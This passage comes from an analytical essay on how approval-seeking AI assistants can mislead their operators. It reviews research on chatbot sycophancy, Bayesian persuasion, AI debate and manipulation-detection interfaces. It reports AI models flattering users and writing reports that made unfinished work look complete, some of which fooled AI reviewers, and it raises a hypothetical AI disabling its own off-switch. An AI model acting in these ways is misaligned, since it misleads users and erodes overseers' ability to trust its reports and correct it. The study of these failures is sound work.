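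This is the same problem as the hospital manager's, where a liking for confident prose outweighed accuracy. OpenAI's main signal penalised sycophancy, but the new signal partly outweighed it, which could happen without anyone wanting a flattering model.

OpenAI had some warning. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a few testers found the model slightly "off", but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. Users had responded well in A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a product, and OpenAI released the model. People complained once it was in general use. Users seem to have liked single answers more than the pattern across many of them.

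OpenAI's account supports the explanation that the model was seeking high ratings, but it is the company's diagnosis after the fact, not an experiment in which only the thumbs-up reward changed. It also doesn't report how often the model misled anyone.

### Why flattery earns higher ratings

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) gives good reason to doubt that users would mark down a sycophantic answer that was bad for them. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, one exchange with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility in a personal conflict and to repair it.

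The preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describes two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a dispute in which members of an online forum had blamed the narrator. They then read an AI reply that either took the narrator's side or agreed with the forum, and answered questions as if they were the narrator. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with an AI that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

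| Effect of the sycophantic AI, in points on a scale from 1 to 7 | Invented dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.46 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. They rated the sycophantic answers about half a point higher. An assistant that seeks only approval and predicts these ratings perfectly would therefore give the sycophantic answers.

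The researchers made the AI sycophantic themselves, so the experiments show how judges react, not what training produces. Both experiments compare the sycophantic AI with the other version, so part of the gap may come from the other version convincing people that they had behaved badly. Nobody could check who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so someone who leaves a conversation feeling more in the right may sometimes be correct.

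Still, the invented disputes had a clear majority verdict, and deployed models often contradict such verdicts. Given forum posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, 11 models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

An exploratory finding relevant to framing was that the sycophantic AI mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and said less about how that person might see it. A user could agree with every sentence of such an answer without noticing that it left out the other person.

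### Ratings in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence outside the laboratory by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Another copy of Claude labelled each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over personal decisions. The researchers call this disempowerment *potential* because they could seldom see what the user went on to believe or do.

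Severe potential to distort beliefs was rare, appearing in about 0.076% of conversations, or roughly one in 1,300. Milder cases were common in some areas. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% on software. Claude distorted beliefs most often by endorsing what the user already thought, next most often by giving precise answers to questions nobody could answer precisely, and less often by inventing things outright.

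Sharma and colleagues studied how users rated such exchanges, using conversations that people had sent to Anthropic with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Exchanges with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline, for all three kinds of distortion. A company that trained a model on those ratings alone would therefore reward the exchanges it should be most worried about.

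Users may give a thumbs-up for reasons other than the distortion. People who discuss a painful break-up might rate more generously than people whose program won't run, and only some users rate anything. The labels are also rough. Claude's labels were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so labeling everything "mild" would miss by more than one level only on the severe cases.

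The result of another of their tests looks more like a near-tie. The researchers took a preference model, a kind of reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and had it compare replies to artificial prompts. It didn't reliably penalise replies with more potential to disempower the user, and sometimes preferred them. If a reward model is nearly indifferent to how far a reply takes over someone's judgement, a habit unrelated to ratings could decide which reply the assistant gives. But neither this test nor the conversations can establish where Claude's habits came from. Developers now train models on much besides human ratings, including written principles and artificial data.

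Some users also sent messages that Claude had drafted for them and only later regretted it, so a rating given on the day would not have reflected their regret. They told Claude that the words hadn't sounded like their own and that they should have trusted their intuition.

### Reports of unfinished work

Someone who hands a week of research to an AI may know only what he reads in its report, whereas a flattered user has at least some idea of his own quarrel. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes giving long, difficult tasks to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often skipped the hardest parts, stopped early and wrote reports that made the work look complete. A typical report had a long list of achievements, sometimes with tick marks.

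Greenblatt also had AI systems review the work. The reports sometimes convinced these reviewers that a model had done something it hadn't, occasionally even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. The reviewers' scores could be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress, partly because runs in which a model cheated and exaggerated looked better despite getting less done.

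Few of these reports contained a plain lie. A model often mentioned that something was missing, but in a section on limitations and without making clear that it had skipped part of the job. Similarly, the charity's director found the flood risk in the insurance section. When Greenblatt asked a model directly whether it had followed all its instructions, it usually admitted at once that it hadn't.

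Greenblatt calls the pattern apparent-success-seeking. He suspects that graders in training rewarded work that looked finished on tasks they couldn't easily check, which left the models with a mix of habits that had once earned reward. He doesn't think the models are carrying out a plan to deceive. If he is right, they first misled graders in seeking higher ratings, but now mislead people with hardly any aim. Such a model could keep burying its omissions even when working for an operator whose approval didn't depend on where it put them.

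His evidence is his own impressions as an experienced user, and he gives no counts. He deliberately pushes the models to the edge of their abilities, and he can't always tell a misleading report from an honest failure. Opus 4.6 already did better than 4.5, and he gave about a 70% chance that the problem would be much reduced within a year on tasks of similar relative difficulty. He expects it to last longest in fields where experts disagree and checking the work is nearly as hard as doing it.

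He also found the models much worse than he had expected from Anthropic's system cards, which report a developer's tests of a new model. He blames this partly on his unusual tasks and partly on Anthropic fitting its models too closely to its own measurements, and he thinks commercial pressure may have contributed. Williams and colleagues' models also looked harmless on standard tests, because the tests didn't resemble the conversations in which the models misbehaved.

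### Quick ratings and considered approval

Christiano's assistant is supposed to be guided by what its operator would say after long thought. Wen and colleagues' judges had between three and ten minutes, ChatGPT's users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and Cheng and colleagues' participants gave their ratings at the end of a single session. An advocate of approval-direction can argue that these people were hurried or poorly informed, and would have judged differently with more time and information.

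In several cases this is very likely true. The traveller would take back the thumbs-up on finding there was no ticket. A reader of one of Greenblatt's reports could ask whether the work was finished. Wen and colleagues' control run is also some evidence. People with no time limit had settled the correct answers to the reading questions, so training on those answers was a little like training on considered approval of the model's choice, and it avoided most of the increase in misleading persuasion.

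It is harder to predict how more time would affect a person who has quarrelled with a friend. He can't check his conclusions against a known answer, and if he thinks the matter over with the same assistant, he may only grow more certain. An operator who relied on longer reflection would need information that the assistant hadn't already shaped.

None of these studies trained a model on considered approval of its reasoning, so none tests the full design. They do suggest that a designer would start with a model that has learned from ratings to agree with the user, sound surer than it should and make its work look complete, as such models tend to do. Further training on considered approval would remove whatever the operator objected to after long thought, but leave milder forms she didn't mind, such as a warm tone towards her own plan or a true but reassuring first paragraph. These habits share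 a consistent bias because quick ratings once rewarded them. How far they could still mislead her depends on how well she can allow for them as she reads.

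## How far a rational operator is protected

The hospital manager may read far more carefully than the hurried judges in those studies. She might weigh every fact in a briefing correctly, suspect that it leaves things out, and allow for how her assistant tends to choose facts. Economists and cognitive scientists have worked out how well each of these defences protects a perfectly rational reader. Most of their models include a persuader who wants something, so they need some adjusting for an assistant that doesn't.

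"Rational" here means that the reader follows Bayes' rule. She starts with a probability that a claim is true, called her prior. Whenever she sees new evidence, she multiplies her odds by how many times more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

### Weighing the evidence correctly

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants only to reach the correct verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but he must by law report the full result. The judge knows which investigation the prosecutor chose and why.

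If he doesn't investigate, she acquits everyone. If he runs a perfect test, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. He does better with a flawed test that incriminates every guilty defendant and also a share q of the innocent ones. The probability that an incriminated defendant is guilty is then

Pr(guilty | incriminated) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q).

The judge convicts if this is at least 0.5, so the prosecutor can raise q to 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, the test then incriminates all 30 guilty people and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. She convicts all 60, although she knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions. She has made no error, because each person she convicts has a 0.5 probability of being guilty, which meets her threshold.

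Rationality does limit the prosecutor in one way, because the judge's beliefs after the test must average out to her prior. The judge ends at 0.5 for 60 defendants and at 0 for the other 40, which averages to her prior of 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0). Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit, since for any spread of beliefs with that average, some honest test produces it. If a reader starts at probability p and acts only when she reaches a higher probability t, a persuader can therefore get her to act at most p/t of the time. For the judge, this is 0.3/0.5, or 60%.

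Suppose the hospital manager knows that 60 of every 100 plans are safe, and goes ahead with a plan when her confidence that it is safe reaches 0.80. Even a persuader who wanted every plan to go ahead could get her to accept at most 75 in 100 (0.60/0.80), made up of the 60 safe plans and 15 of the 40 unsafe ones. In the earlier example, the habit of confident prose led her to go ahead with all 100, including all 40 unsafe ones. That can't happen to a manager who knows about the habit and updates correctly, because she ignores prose that sounds equally confident about every plan.

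An operator who updates correctly is also, on average and by her own standards, no worse off than if she had read nothing. The judge is right about 70 defendants in 100 whether or not the prosecutor runs his flawed test. The manager loses four times as much from an unsafe move as she gains from a safe one, so 60 safe moves and 15 unsafe ones leave her exactly as well off as if she had moved nobody, and only the persuader benefits from the information. A fully informative briefing would have let her make the 60 safe moves and avoid the other 15.

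He gains only because the manager's decision is all or nothing. If she moved patients in proportion to her confidence, his choice of briefings could not raise the average number she moved, because it could not raise her average confidence.

The limit on average belief doesn't depend on the persuader's motives. If an assistant with no aim happened to write reassuringly about all 60 safe plans and 15 of the unsafe ones, the manager would make the same decisions as if it had schemed. But the limit does depend on what she knows about the persuader's strategy. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge sees which test the prosecutor chose, and Little (2023), surveying models of persuasion with fully rational targets, makes it part of the definition that the target understands the speaker's strategy. Training fixes an assistant's habits before the manager asks anything, much as the prosecutor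 settles on a test before he sees the result. But the manager isn't shown those habits, whereas the prosecutor has to show the judge his test.

### Suspecting what is missing

A reader who can't see how a writer chooses facts may be able to work it out from what the writer wants. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller whose box could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie, but he can be vague. If he says "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by saying "at least seven". If he says nothing, she concludes the box is empty. The seller foresees this, so he states the true number. The argument works even if he has no competitors and will never see the buyer again.

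Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and may conceal any of them. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that the salesman withholds information only if it is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. Milgrom's result assumes that communication costs nothing and that the buyer can detect when the salesman is withholding something.

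Neither condition holds for the hospital briefing. The manager doesn't have time to read hundreds of small facts, so any useful briefing leaves most of them out. She also doesn't know what is in the assistant's file. She knows the building has a lift, so she can notice when a briefing leaves it out, but she can't notice the omission of a problem she has never heard of.

People are also less suspicious than the theory requires, even when suspicion is easy. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, recruited 324 people to play a simple game for 45 rounds. In each round, a computer showed one player, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender could report it truthfully to the other player, the receiver, or leave the receiver's screen blank. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more for high ones,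 and everyone knew this. According to the theory, senders should report everything except perhaps a 1, and receivers should guess 1 whenever the screen is blank.

Senders reported more than 90% of fours and fives and more than 80% of threes, but only 44.5% of twos and 11% of ones. Receivers who never learned the results of their guesses guessed about 2.25 on average when the screen was blank, so a sender with a 2 gained by staying silent. In a version with numbers up to 10, receivers guessed 3.4 on average when the screen was blank, but the withheld numbers averaged 2.6.

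When Jin and colleagues told players the true number after every round, the average guess after silence fell to 1.9, and senders eventually disclosed nearly everything but the lowest numbers. When players got no feedback and stayed in one role, neither side improved significantly over the 45 rounds. When players took both roles without feedback, those who had hidden low numbers as senders were still too trusting as receivers.

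These receivers knew that a blank screen meant someone had chosen to hide a number, and what that person stood to gain. The manager may know neither, and she usually gets feedback only when a decision goes badly wrong. If she turns down a safe plan because of a gloomy briefing, she may never learn that the plan was safe.

Her position is even worse if the assistant has no motive she could draw inferences from. Suppose the lift works in 60 of every 100 buildings. If a briefing doesn't mention the lift, what she should conclude depends entirely on how the assistant decides whether to mention it.

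| When the assistant mentions the lift | Chance that an unmentioned lift works |
|---|---|
| Only if it works | 0% |
| 90% of the time if it works, 30% if it is faulty | 18% |
| Half the time in either case | 60% |
| Only if it is faulty | 100% |

Extreme scepticism is right for the salesman in the top row but would be a serious mistake with an assistant that follows the conventions of safety reports and mentions equipment only when something is wrong with it. A suspicious reader who knows a writer's motive can predict the writer's rule for what to mention without having observed it. If there is no motive, she has to learn the rule some other way.

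Her suspicion could still change how an assistant that seeks her approval behaves. If she gives low ratings to briefings that omit the lift, the assistant has a reason to mention it, just as Grossman's seller has a reason to count his apples. This is an advantage of approval-direction, and it works even if the assistant has no motive to mislead. But it works only for omissions she can recognise. If she penalised all omissions equally, the assistant would give her the entire file, and would again influence her by choosing what to put on the first page.

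### Being wrong about how the adviser chooses

Two papers from February 2026 examine what happens when a rational person consults a sycophantic chatbot. They differ mainly in what the person knows about the chatbot.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes a user who does not know that the chatbot is sycophantic. She forms a hypothesis from some initial evidence and tells it to the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would ignore her hypothesis and send examples drawn from the world as it is, and she would gradually approach the truth. The sycophantic chatbot sends examples she would expect to see if her hypothesis were correct. She takes them for independent evidence and updates by Bayes' rule.

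Suppose a manager is 60% sure that a plan is safe, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and tells the assistant she thinks it is safe. The assistant then sends her facts, each with a two-in-three chance of being reassuring, the usual rate for a safe plan. Each reassuring fact doubles her odds, and each worrying one halves them. After nine facts, she has typically seen six reassuring and three worrying ones, so her odds are 12 to 1 and she is 92% sure. She would have become this confident just as quickly if the plan had been unsafe, because the mix of facts depended on her guess and not on the plan.

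Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief across many such users doesn't change. If 60% of managers guess "safe" and 40% guess "unsafe", the first group grows surer of safety and the second surer of danger, but the average belief in safety stays at 0.60. The same limit constrained the prosecutor, but here it doesn't protect anyone. When the judge puts the probability of guilt at 0.5, half of the defendants are guilty, but when these managers put the probability of safety at 0.92, only 60% of their plans are safe, an error that checking the average belief alone would not reveal.

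Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with 557 people and a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". Over three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied new examples. The researchers gave the model different instructions for different groups.

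| How the model chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| However it liked | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

When the researchers let the model choose the examples, it did about as much harm as when they told it to confirm people's guesses. When they told it only to be enthusiastic and make people feel clever, 11.8% of participants found the rule. Participants quit the random version most often, which may have inflated its result a little, but the gap between 29.5% and 5.9% is too large for dropout to explain. The difference in discovery rates between the confirming and contradicting versions could be due to chance.

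This experiment comes closer than the persuasion experiments to showing what an ordinary assistant does when nobody has given it a side to argue. GPT-5.1 wasn't told to persuade anyone, and an example such as 8, 10, 12 is a true instance of the rule. The model influenced people only by its choice of examples. The experiment doesn't establish a near-tie, because nobody measured whether participants would have approved of more useful examples just as much. The task was also a five-minute puzzle with nothing at stake, and people may hold beliefs about their work or families more firmly.

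### Knowing the bias but not its strength

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, give the user more knowledge. Their model is meant to explain cases in which people came to hold outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. The user starts by giving a claim a 0.5 probability of being true. In each round, she states an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence and tells her about one. It chooses at random if the reply is impartial, but if the reply is sycophantic, it chooses whichever piece will most strengthen the opinion she just stated. The chatbot doesn't promote a view of its own or plan beyond the current round.

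Selection alone can do a lot of harm, even if the chatbot reports only true evidence. Suppose the hospital's plan is unsafe but the manager says she thinks it is safe. With the numbers Chandra and colleagues use, each piece of evidence is reassuring with probability 3/5 if the plan is safe and 2/5 if it isn't. The assistant has two pieces and reports a reassuring one if it can. The chance that at least one is reassuring is

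Unsafe plan: 1 − (3/5)² = 64%.

Safe plan: 1 − (2/5)² = 84%.

So she hears something reassuring 64% of the time, even though the plan is unsafe. If she thinks the assistant chose at random, she multiplies her odds that the plan is safe by (3/5)/(2/5), or 1.5. If she knows how it chose, she multiplies them by only 84/64, or about 1.3. When it reports a worrying fact, she also knows that both pieces were worrying, so she divides her odds by 2.25 instead of 1.5. She can still learn the truth from a flatterer whose rule she knows, though more slowly than from a full report.

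Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every level of sycophancy, from a chatbot that never flatters to one that always does. They counted how often the user at some point became at least 99% sure of the false answer, and compared this with the rate for an impartial chatbot.

| What the user assumes | What the chatbot may report | How often she becomes sure of the false answer |
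|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is impartial | Anything, including falsehoods | Rises with sycophancy, from almost never to half the time |
| The chatbot is impartial | Only true evidence | Less often, but still rises with sycophancy |
| It may flatter her to some unknown degree | Anything, including falsehoods | Much less often, but above the impartial rate when 10% to 50% of replies are sycophantic |
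| It may flatter her to some unknown degree | Only true evidence | Also low, but above the impartial rate when 20% or more of replies are sycophantic |

A user who suspects flattery uses the chatbot's replies to estimate both how sycophantic it is and whether a claim is true. If it flatters her constantly and makes things up, she soon notices and stops listening. A chatbot that flatters her with carefully chosen facts misleads her more often than one that invents them. Chandra and colleagues think this is because choosing facts leaves weaker statistical evidence than inventing them. So making an assistant truthful may make its bias harder for a wary user to detect.

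The phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" overstates the problem, because the users in the top two rows of the table reason correctly from a false belief about the chatbot that they never question. A wary user who starts out evenly split between the two answers has at most about a 1% chance of becoming 99% sure of the false one. To become that sure, she must see a conversation that is at least 99 times as likely if that answer is right as if it is wrong. When the answer is wrong, the total probability of all such conversations is at most 1/99. This limit applies to her average risk over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible, provided she weights them correctly. Her risk could be higher at a particular level.

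Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining increase is small in some cases, and rightly add that a small increase matters when a billion people use a product. For one manager making one decision, though, the model's results are mostly encouraging about how much knowledge can protect them.

It is less clear whether she can get that knowledge. The wary user in the model already knows the exact form of the bias and has only one number left to estimate. A real assistant might open with good news, prefer tidy explanations or put bad news in the appendix. The 1% limit doesn't apply to a habit she hasn't thought of. Suspicion alone may not help much. Chandra and colleagues cite transcripts from two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who kept spiralling after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them.

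In both papers, the chatbot can cater to the user's opinion only because she states it. The manager could therefore ask for the evidence on the plan without saying what she hopes to hear. This should help against sycophancy, although an assistant may guess her view from the way she asks. It wouldn't stop an assistant from writing confidently out of habit, whatever she thought.

### When the assistant knows more than its operator

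So far, the manager has known how to weigh a fact once she has it. But an assistant that has learned from the records of thousands of hospital moves may know things she couldn't assess even if she saw them. Christiano uses the term "informed oversight problem" for the difficulty of judging an agent that knows more than you do. In one of his examples, an agent defends a computer system against attackers. Its overseer can watch every bit it sends across the network and still have almost no idea whether those bits are harmless or disastrous. The overseer has to be able to detect any trouble the agent knows it is causing in order to give it a reason not to cause trouble deliberately.

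The overseer would be safe if she disapproved of anything she didn't understand, but she would also reject good advice. An experienced agent, like an experienced person, often does things that work for reasons it can't explain. The hospital's assistant, for example, might have learned that moves planned for a particular kind of weekend tend to go wrong. If the manager rejects all advice of this sort, she loses much of the benefit of consulting the assistant.

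Alternatively, she could ask the assistant to explain itself. An explanation helps if she can check it, for example by looking up past moves on similar weekends. Otherwise, she is relying on another selection of true statements from the same source, and this one has to leave out far more because it summarises thousands of cases rather than one file. Seeing the assistant's training data might not help, because she would need years to learn from it what the assistant has learned.

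The operator's ignorance also weakens all three defences. She can't judge how much weight to give a pattern if she can't evaluate it, she can't notice that a fact is missing if she doesn't know it exists, and she can't discover that the assistant chooses its facts badly unless she has some idea of what else it could have chosen.

Christiano hopes the overseer can have help. If she can consult many copies of an earlier assistant, each working on part of the problem, the team might know everything the newer assistant knows. This would help a great deal against an assistant that is plotting something, because somebody on the team could spot the plot. It is less clear that it would help against a flaw that nobody is exploiting on purpose. Training can reward a line of thought that happens to make overseers overconfident, even if the assistant never thinks about its overseer. A team looking for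 attempts to influence the overseer would then find none. If the copies came from the same training, they might also share the newer assistant's habits and find nothing odd about what it tells her.

### A second adviser

Consulting several advisers can protect even an unsophisticated listener, as Milgrom and the economist John Roberts showed in 1986. If the advisers are well informed and their interests are sufficiently opposed, then whenever she is about to make a wrong decision, one of them will prefer the right decision and produce the evidence for it. She doesn't need to work out what an adviser's silence implies, because the others have reasons to supply what one adviser leaves out.

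The protection comes from the conflict between the advisers, not their number. Suppose the manager's assistant writes a reassuring briefing for 90% of safe plans and 45% of unsafe ones. A reassuring briefing should then double her odds that the plan is safe, which raises her probability from 0.60 to 0.75, just short of the 0.80 she needs to go ahead. A second, equally reliable assistant also reassures her. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first assistant's, her odds double again and her probability rises to 0.86. If it always reassures her about the same plans as the first, its briefing adds no information and she should stay at 0.75. If she wrongly treats their mistakes as unrelated, she will move the patients when she shouldn't.

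If the manager buys the second assistant from another company, its mistakes may still be related to the first one's. Developers train their models on much of the same text and on similar kinds of human ratings, and the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested shared a tendency to take the user's side. The manager would need to know how often the two assistants are wrong together, and she can't learn that from one pair of briefings that agree.

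Even advisers with real differences don't always help. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that if advisers lose something by disclosing evidence, each may disclose less when he expects the others to disclose more, and an additional adviser can leave the listener worse off. If they instead lose something by concealing evidence, each discloses more when the others do. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's persuaders compete with explanations instead of evidence, and they push one another towards explanations that fit the past too well.

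AI debate is designed to create the necessary conflict. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge, with a reward for the winner. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie in such a contest. Debate would appeal to the hospital manager because an opponent that is trying to win has a strong reason to bring up the lift at once. Her assistant put it on a back page because nothing favoured one order over another.

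Debate has some experimental support. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models argue about the right answer to questions on stories that the judges couldn't read. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88%, and that of weaker language models acting as judges from 48% to 76%. These questions had definite answers, and the debaters could support their claims with quotations that the judges knew were genuine. The manager's case is harder, because the warranted belief is 0.60. One debater argues that the plan is safe and the other that it isn't, and neither gains by leading her to 0.60, so she may end up closer to whichever argues better.

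In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described another difficulty, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can offer a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can find. Suppose it defends the plan with a calculation of a thousand steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater can insist that there must be an error but can't point to it, and a judge who checks fifty steps at random has only a 5% chance of finding it. She also can't reject every argument she hasn't fully checked, because many good arguments are just as long.

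A mathematical result from 2025 partly answers this objection. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras describe a method they call prover-estimator debate, in which one system breaks a claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses, but only if the argument is stable, meaning roughly that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny errors in those estimates. The manager's choice between 0.78 and 0.82 could easily be unstable in this sense. The proof also concerns dishonest arguments, whereas the manager's problem began with an honest one.

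Debate also adds a risk, because it replaces an assistant that wasn't trying to influence the manager with two that are. The reward for winning gives each a reason to exploit any weakness it can find in her judgement. This may still be worthwhile if each reliably exposes the other's tricks. But where they share a blind spot, such as a fact that neither thinks relevant, neither will correct the other, and she will still face their attempts to persuade her.

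### Labelling manipulation as it happens

A second system could also comment on the first one's advice without arguing for a side. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that does this during a conversation by looking for the 17 tactics on Shen and colleagues' list, such as flattery. When it finds one in a reply, it places a tag beneath the reply. The user can open the tag to see the relevant words highlighted, with an explanation of how they might influence her and what hidden incentive they might serve.

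The researchers first interviewed 12 people who tried a prototype. They liked the tags but mostly ignored a side panel that listed everything the system had detected, and several found the panel overwhelming. The final design keeps the tags and replaces the panel with a shorter summary.

In the main experiment, 488 people sought advice from a language model with a harmful hidden objective. Those who saw the disclosures moved 78% less towards that objective than those who didn't. They also judged the advice more biased and the model less ethical and less reliable. Shen and colleagues found that recognisable tactics barely predict how far people change their minds, so this benefit is much larger than one might expect. That may be partly because the interface also informed people about hidden incentives, which would make many of us discount everything an adviser said.

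Discounting everything the model said was sensible in this experiment because the model always had a harmful objective, but it would be a mistake with an honest adviser. Smith and colleagues worry that warnings could make people distrust AI advice indiscriminately. To find out whether the interface helps people tell good advice from bad, researchers would have to test it with a model that has no hidden objective and see whether users still learn from the model.

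The hospital briefing would probably pass through such an interface untagged. It contains no flattery or false urgency, and there is no hidden incentive to disclose. The manager might even trust it more because the interface had flagged no manipulation.

A label describing the assistant's track record could be more useful to her. It might state that the assistant opens with good news in 95% of its briefings, whether or not the plans later turn out to be safe, or that it is right 60% of the time when it sounds confident. She would then have roughly the knowledge that makes the rational reader in these models hard to mislead. Because one briefing can't reveal these figures, someone would have to compare hundreds of briefings with what happened afterwards, and update the figures whenever the developer changed the model.

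## Whether an assistant can be told not to manipulate

These defences leave most of the work to the manager. It would be simpler to tell the assistant not to manipulate her. An approval-directed assistant might not even need to be told, because people disapprove of manipulation. But her disapproval can affect the choice between the confident, plain and cautious briefings only if she would call some but not all of them manipulative.

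### The convert

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, doubted in the 2018 discussion of Zhu's messiah that telling an assistant not to "manipulate" would work. His example is an AI that converts its user to a religion because a congregation would help the user survive.

Dai holds that no objective standard separates manipulation from education or helpful information, so overseers must rely on their own view or on what they believe the user's view to be. An overseer might regard religious instruction as ordinary education, wrongly believe that the user does, or forget to forbid it. In each case, an AI that is trying to help ends up manipulating the user.

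Another participant tried to settle the matter with extreme cases. An AI that disconnects its own off-switch because you told it to has only obeyed you, but one that does so because you asked it to keep you safe has taken control you never offered. Nobody asked for the conversion either, but it changes how the user thinks and leaves the off-switch working. The participant wasn't sure how to classify that, and said the idea might be ill-defined.

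Dai's claim seems too strong for some questions. Almost anyone would agree that inventing a safety inspection is manipulation, and a hospital can check an assistant's estimates against records of how earlier plans turned out. No such record shows whether a religious conversion brought someone closer to the truth, and a devout overseer and an atheist will judge it differently. Schooling raises the same difficulty because it changes pupils' values along with their knowledge, and some religious groups call secular schooling indoctrination.

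### The valet and the photograph albums

Armstrong argued in the same year that a list of forbidden techniques wouldn't be enough. He imagines a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, asks for the family albums to help him divide his money among his grandnephews. The old man won't look through them all, so the valet can change the will by choosing which pictures of one grandnephew go on top. A better valet would bring a representative selection, or ask which qualities matter to his employer and choose pictures relevant to them.

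Other requests are harder. Suppose the billionaire wants to leave his money to charity, has only vague ideas of what makes a charity good, and asks the valet to teach him. Depending on how the valet explains the subject, the billionaire could end up caring most about low administrative costs, about animals or about his own community. Any of these would fit his original vague ideas.

Armstrong accepts that an AI could learn from examples to avoid threats, tricks and emotional abuse. He thinks this achieves little if the AI can produce the same result through an hour of pleasant conversation. We therefore have to judge the result, by comparing what the person now does, believes or values with an idealised version of what they should do, believe or value. But an AI that can make this comparison has already nearly worked out what people truly value, so Armstrong thinks corrigibility would add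 little.

Christiano replied with a test in which the operator asks the AI what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If the AI says it wants the operator to believe X, the operator says they don't endorse such influence, and a corrigible AI changes its behaviour. If the AI gives an innocent answer, the operator asks related questions and compares the replies. A false answer will probably contradict something else the AI says, unless it keeps up an elaborate set of lies. So after enough questions, the AI is either behaving corrigibly or working hard to deceive the operator. Christiano was hopeful about this as a definition because he saw no unclear cases between the two.

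Suppose the manager tries the test on the assistant that wrote the confident briefing. It answers that it wanted to give her a clear and accurate account of the plan, that it wasn't trying to get her to go ahead, and that it opened with the rehearsals because briefings of this kind usually do. All of this is true, so she won't find an inconsistency however long she questions it, and the assistant passes. Her credence is still 0.85, when the evidence supports 0.60.

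She could have learned more by asking how confident she would be if the briefing had opened with the lift. An honest assistant that could predict her reaction would answer "about 40%". But this question is about the briefing's effect rather than the assistant's aim, which is what Christiano's test is about.

Dai answered Christiano with a similar case. An AI thinks its user should probably value X, so it openly offers to lay out the arguments for and against doing so. It is honest throughout, but it gives some kinds of argument too much weight, and its efforts to make the arguments easy to follow also make them very convincing. The user could ask many questions, get honest answers and still end up convinced of a wrong X. Dai added that X could equally be a factual belief.

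Christiano didn't deny this. He wanted an AI that helps people in the way they want to be helped, and didn't require it to eliminate moral error, which people also commit when they think alone. Dai pointed out that people may have only a vague idea of how they want their values to change, and that the outcome then depends largely on what the AI tends to do. So a tie-breaker would shape the operator's values as well as her beliefs.

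Armstrong thought the test could fail even against an AI that means to manipulate. Such an AI could truthfully answer that it is trying to let its employer write his will to the best of his abilities, as its programming specifies. Armstrong had been working on more modest techniques, such as making an AI indifferent to certain effects on people. At best, he wrote, these turn its manipulation from a process with a goal into a random walk, which roughly describes the hospital manager's manipulation from the start.

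### What the definitions cover

Researchers disagree about whether a manipulator must have an aim. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier definitions and finds that they rely on four ideas: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

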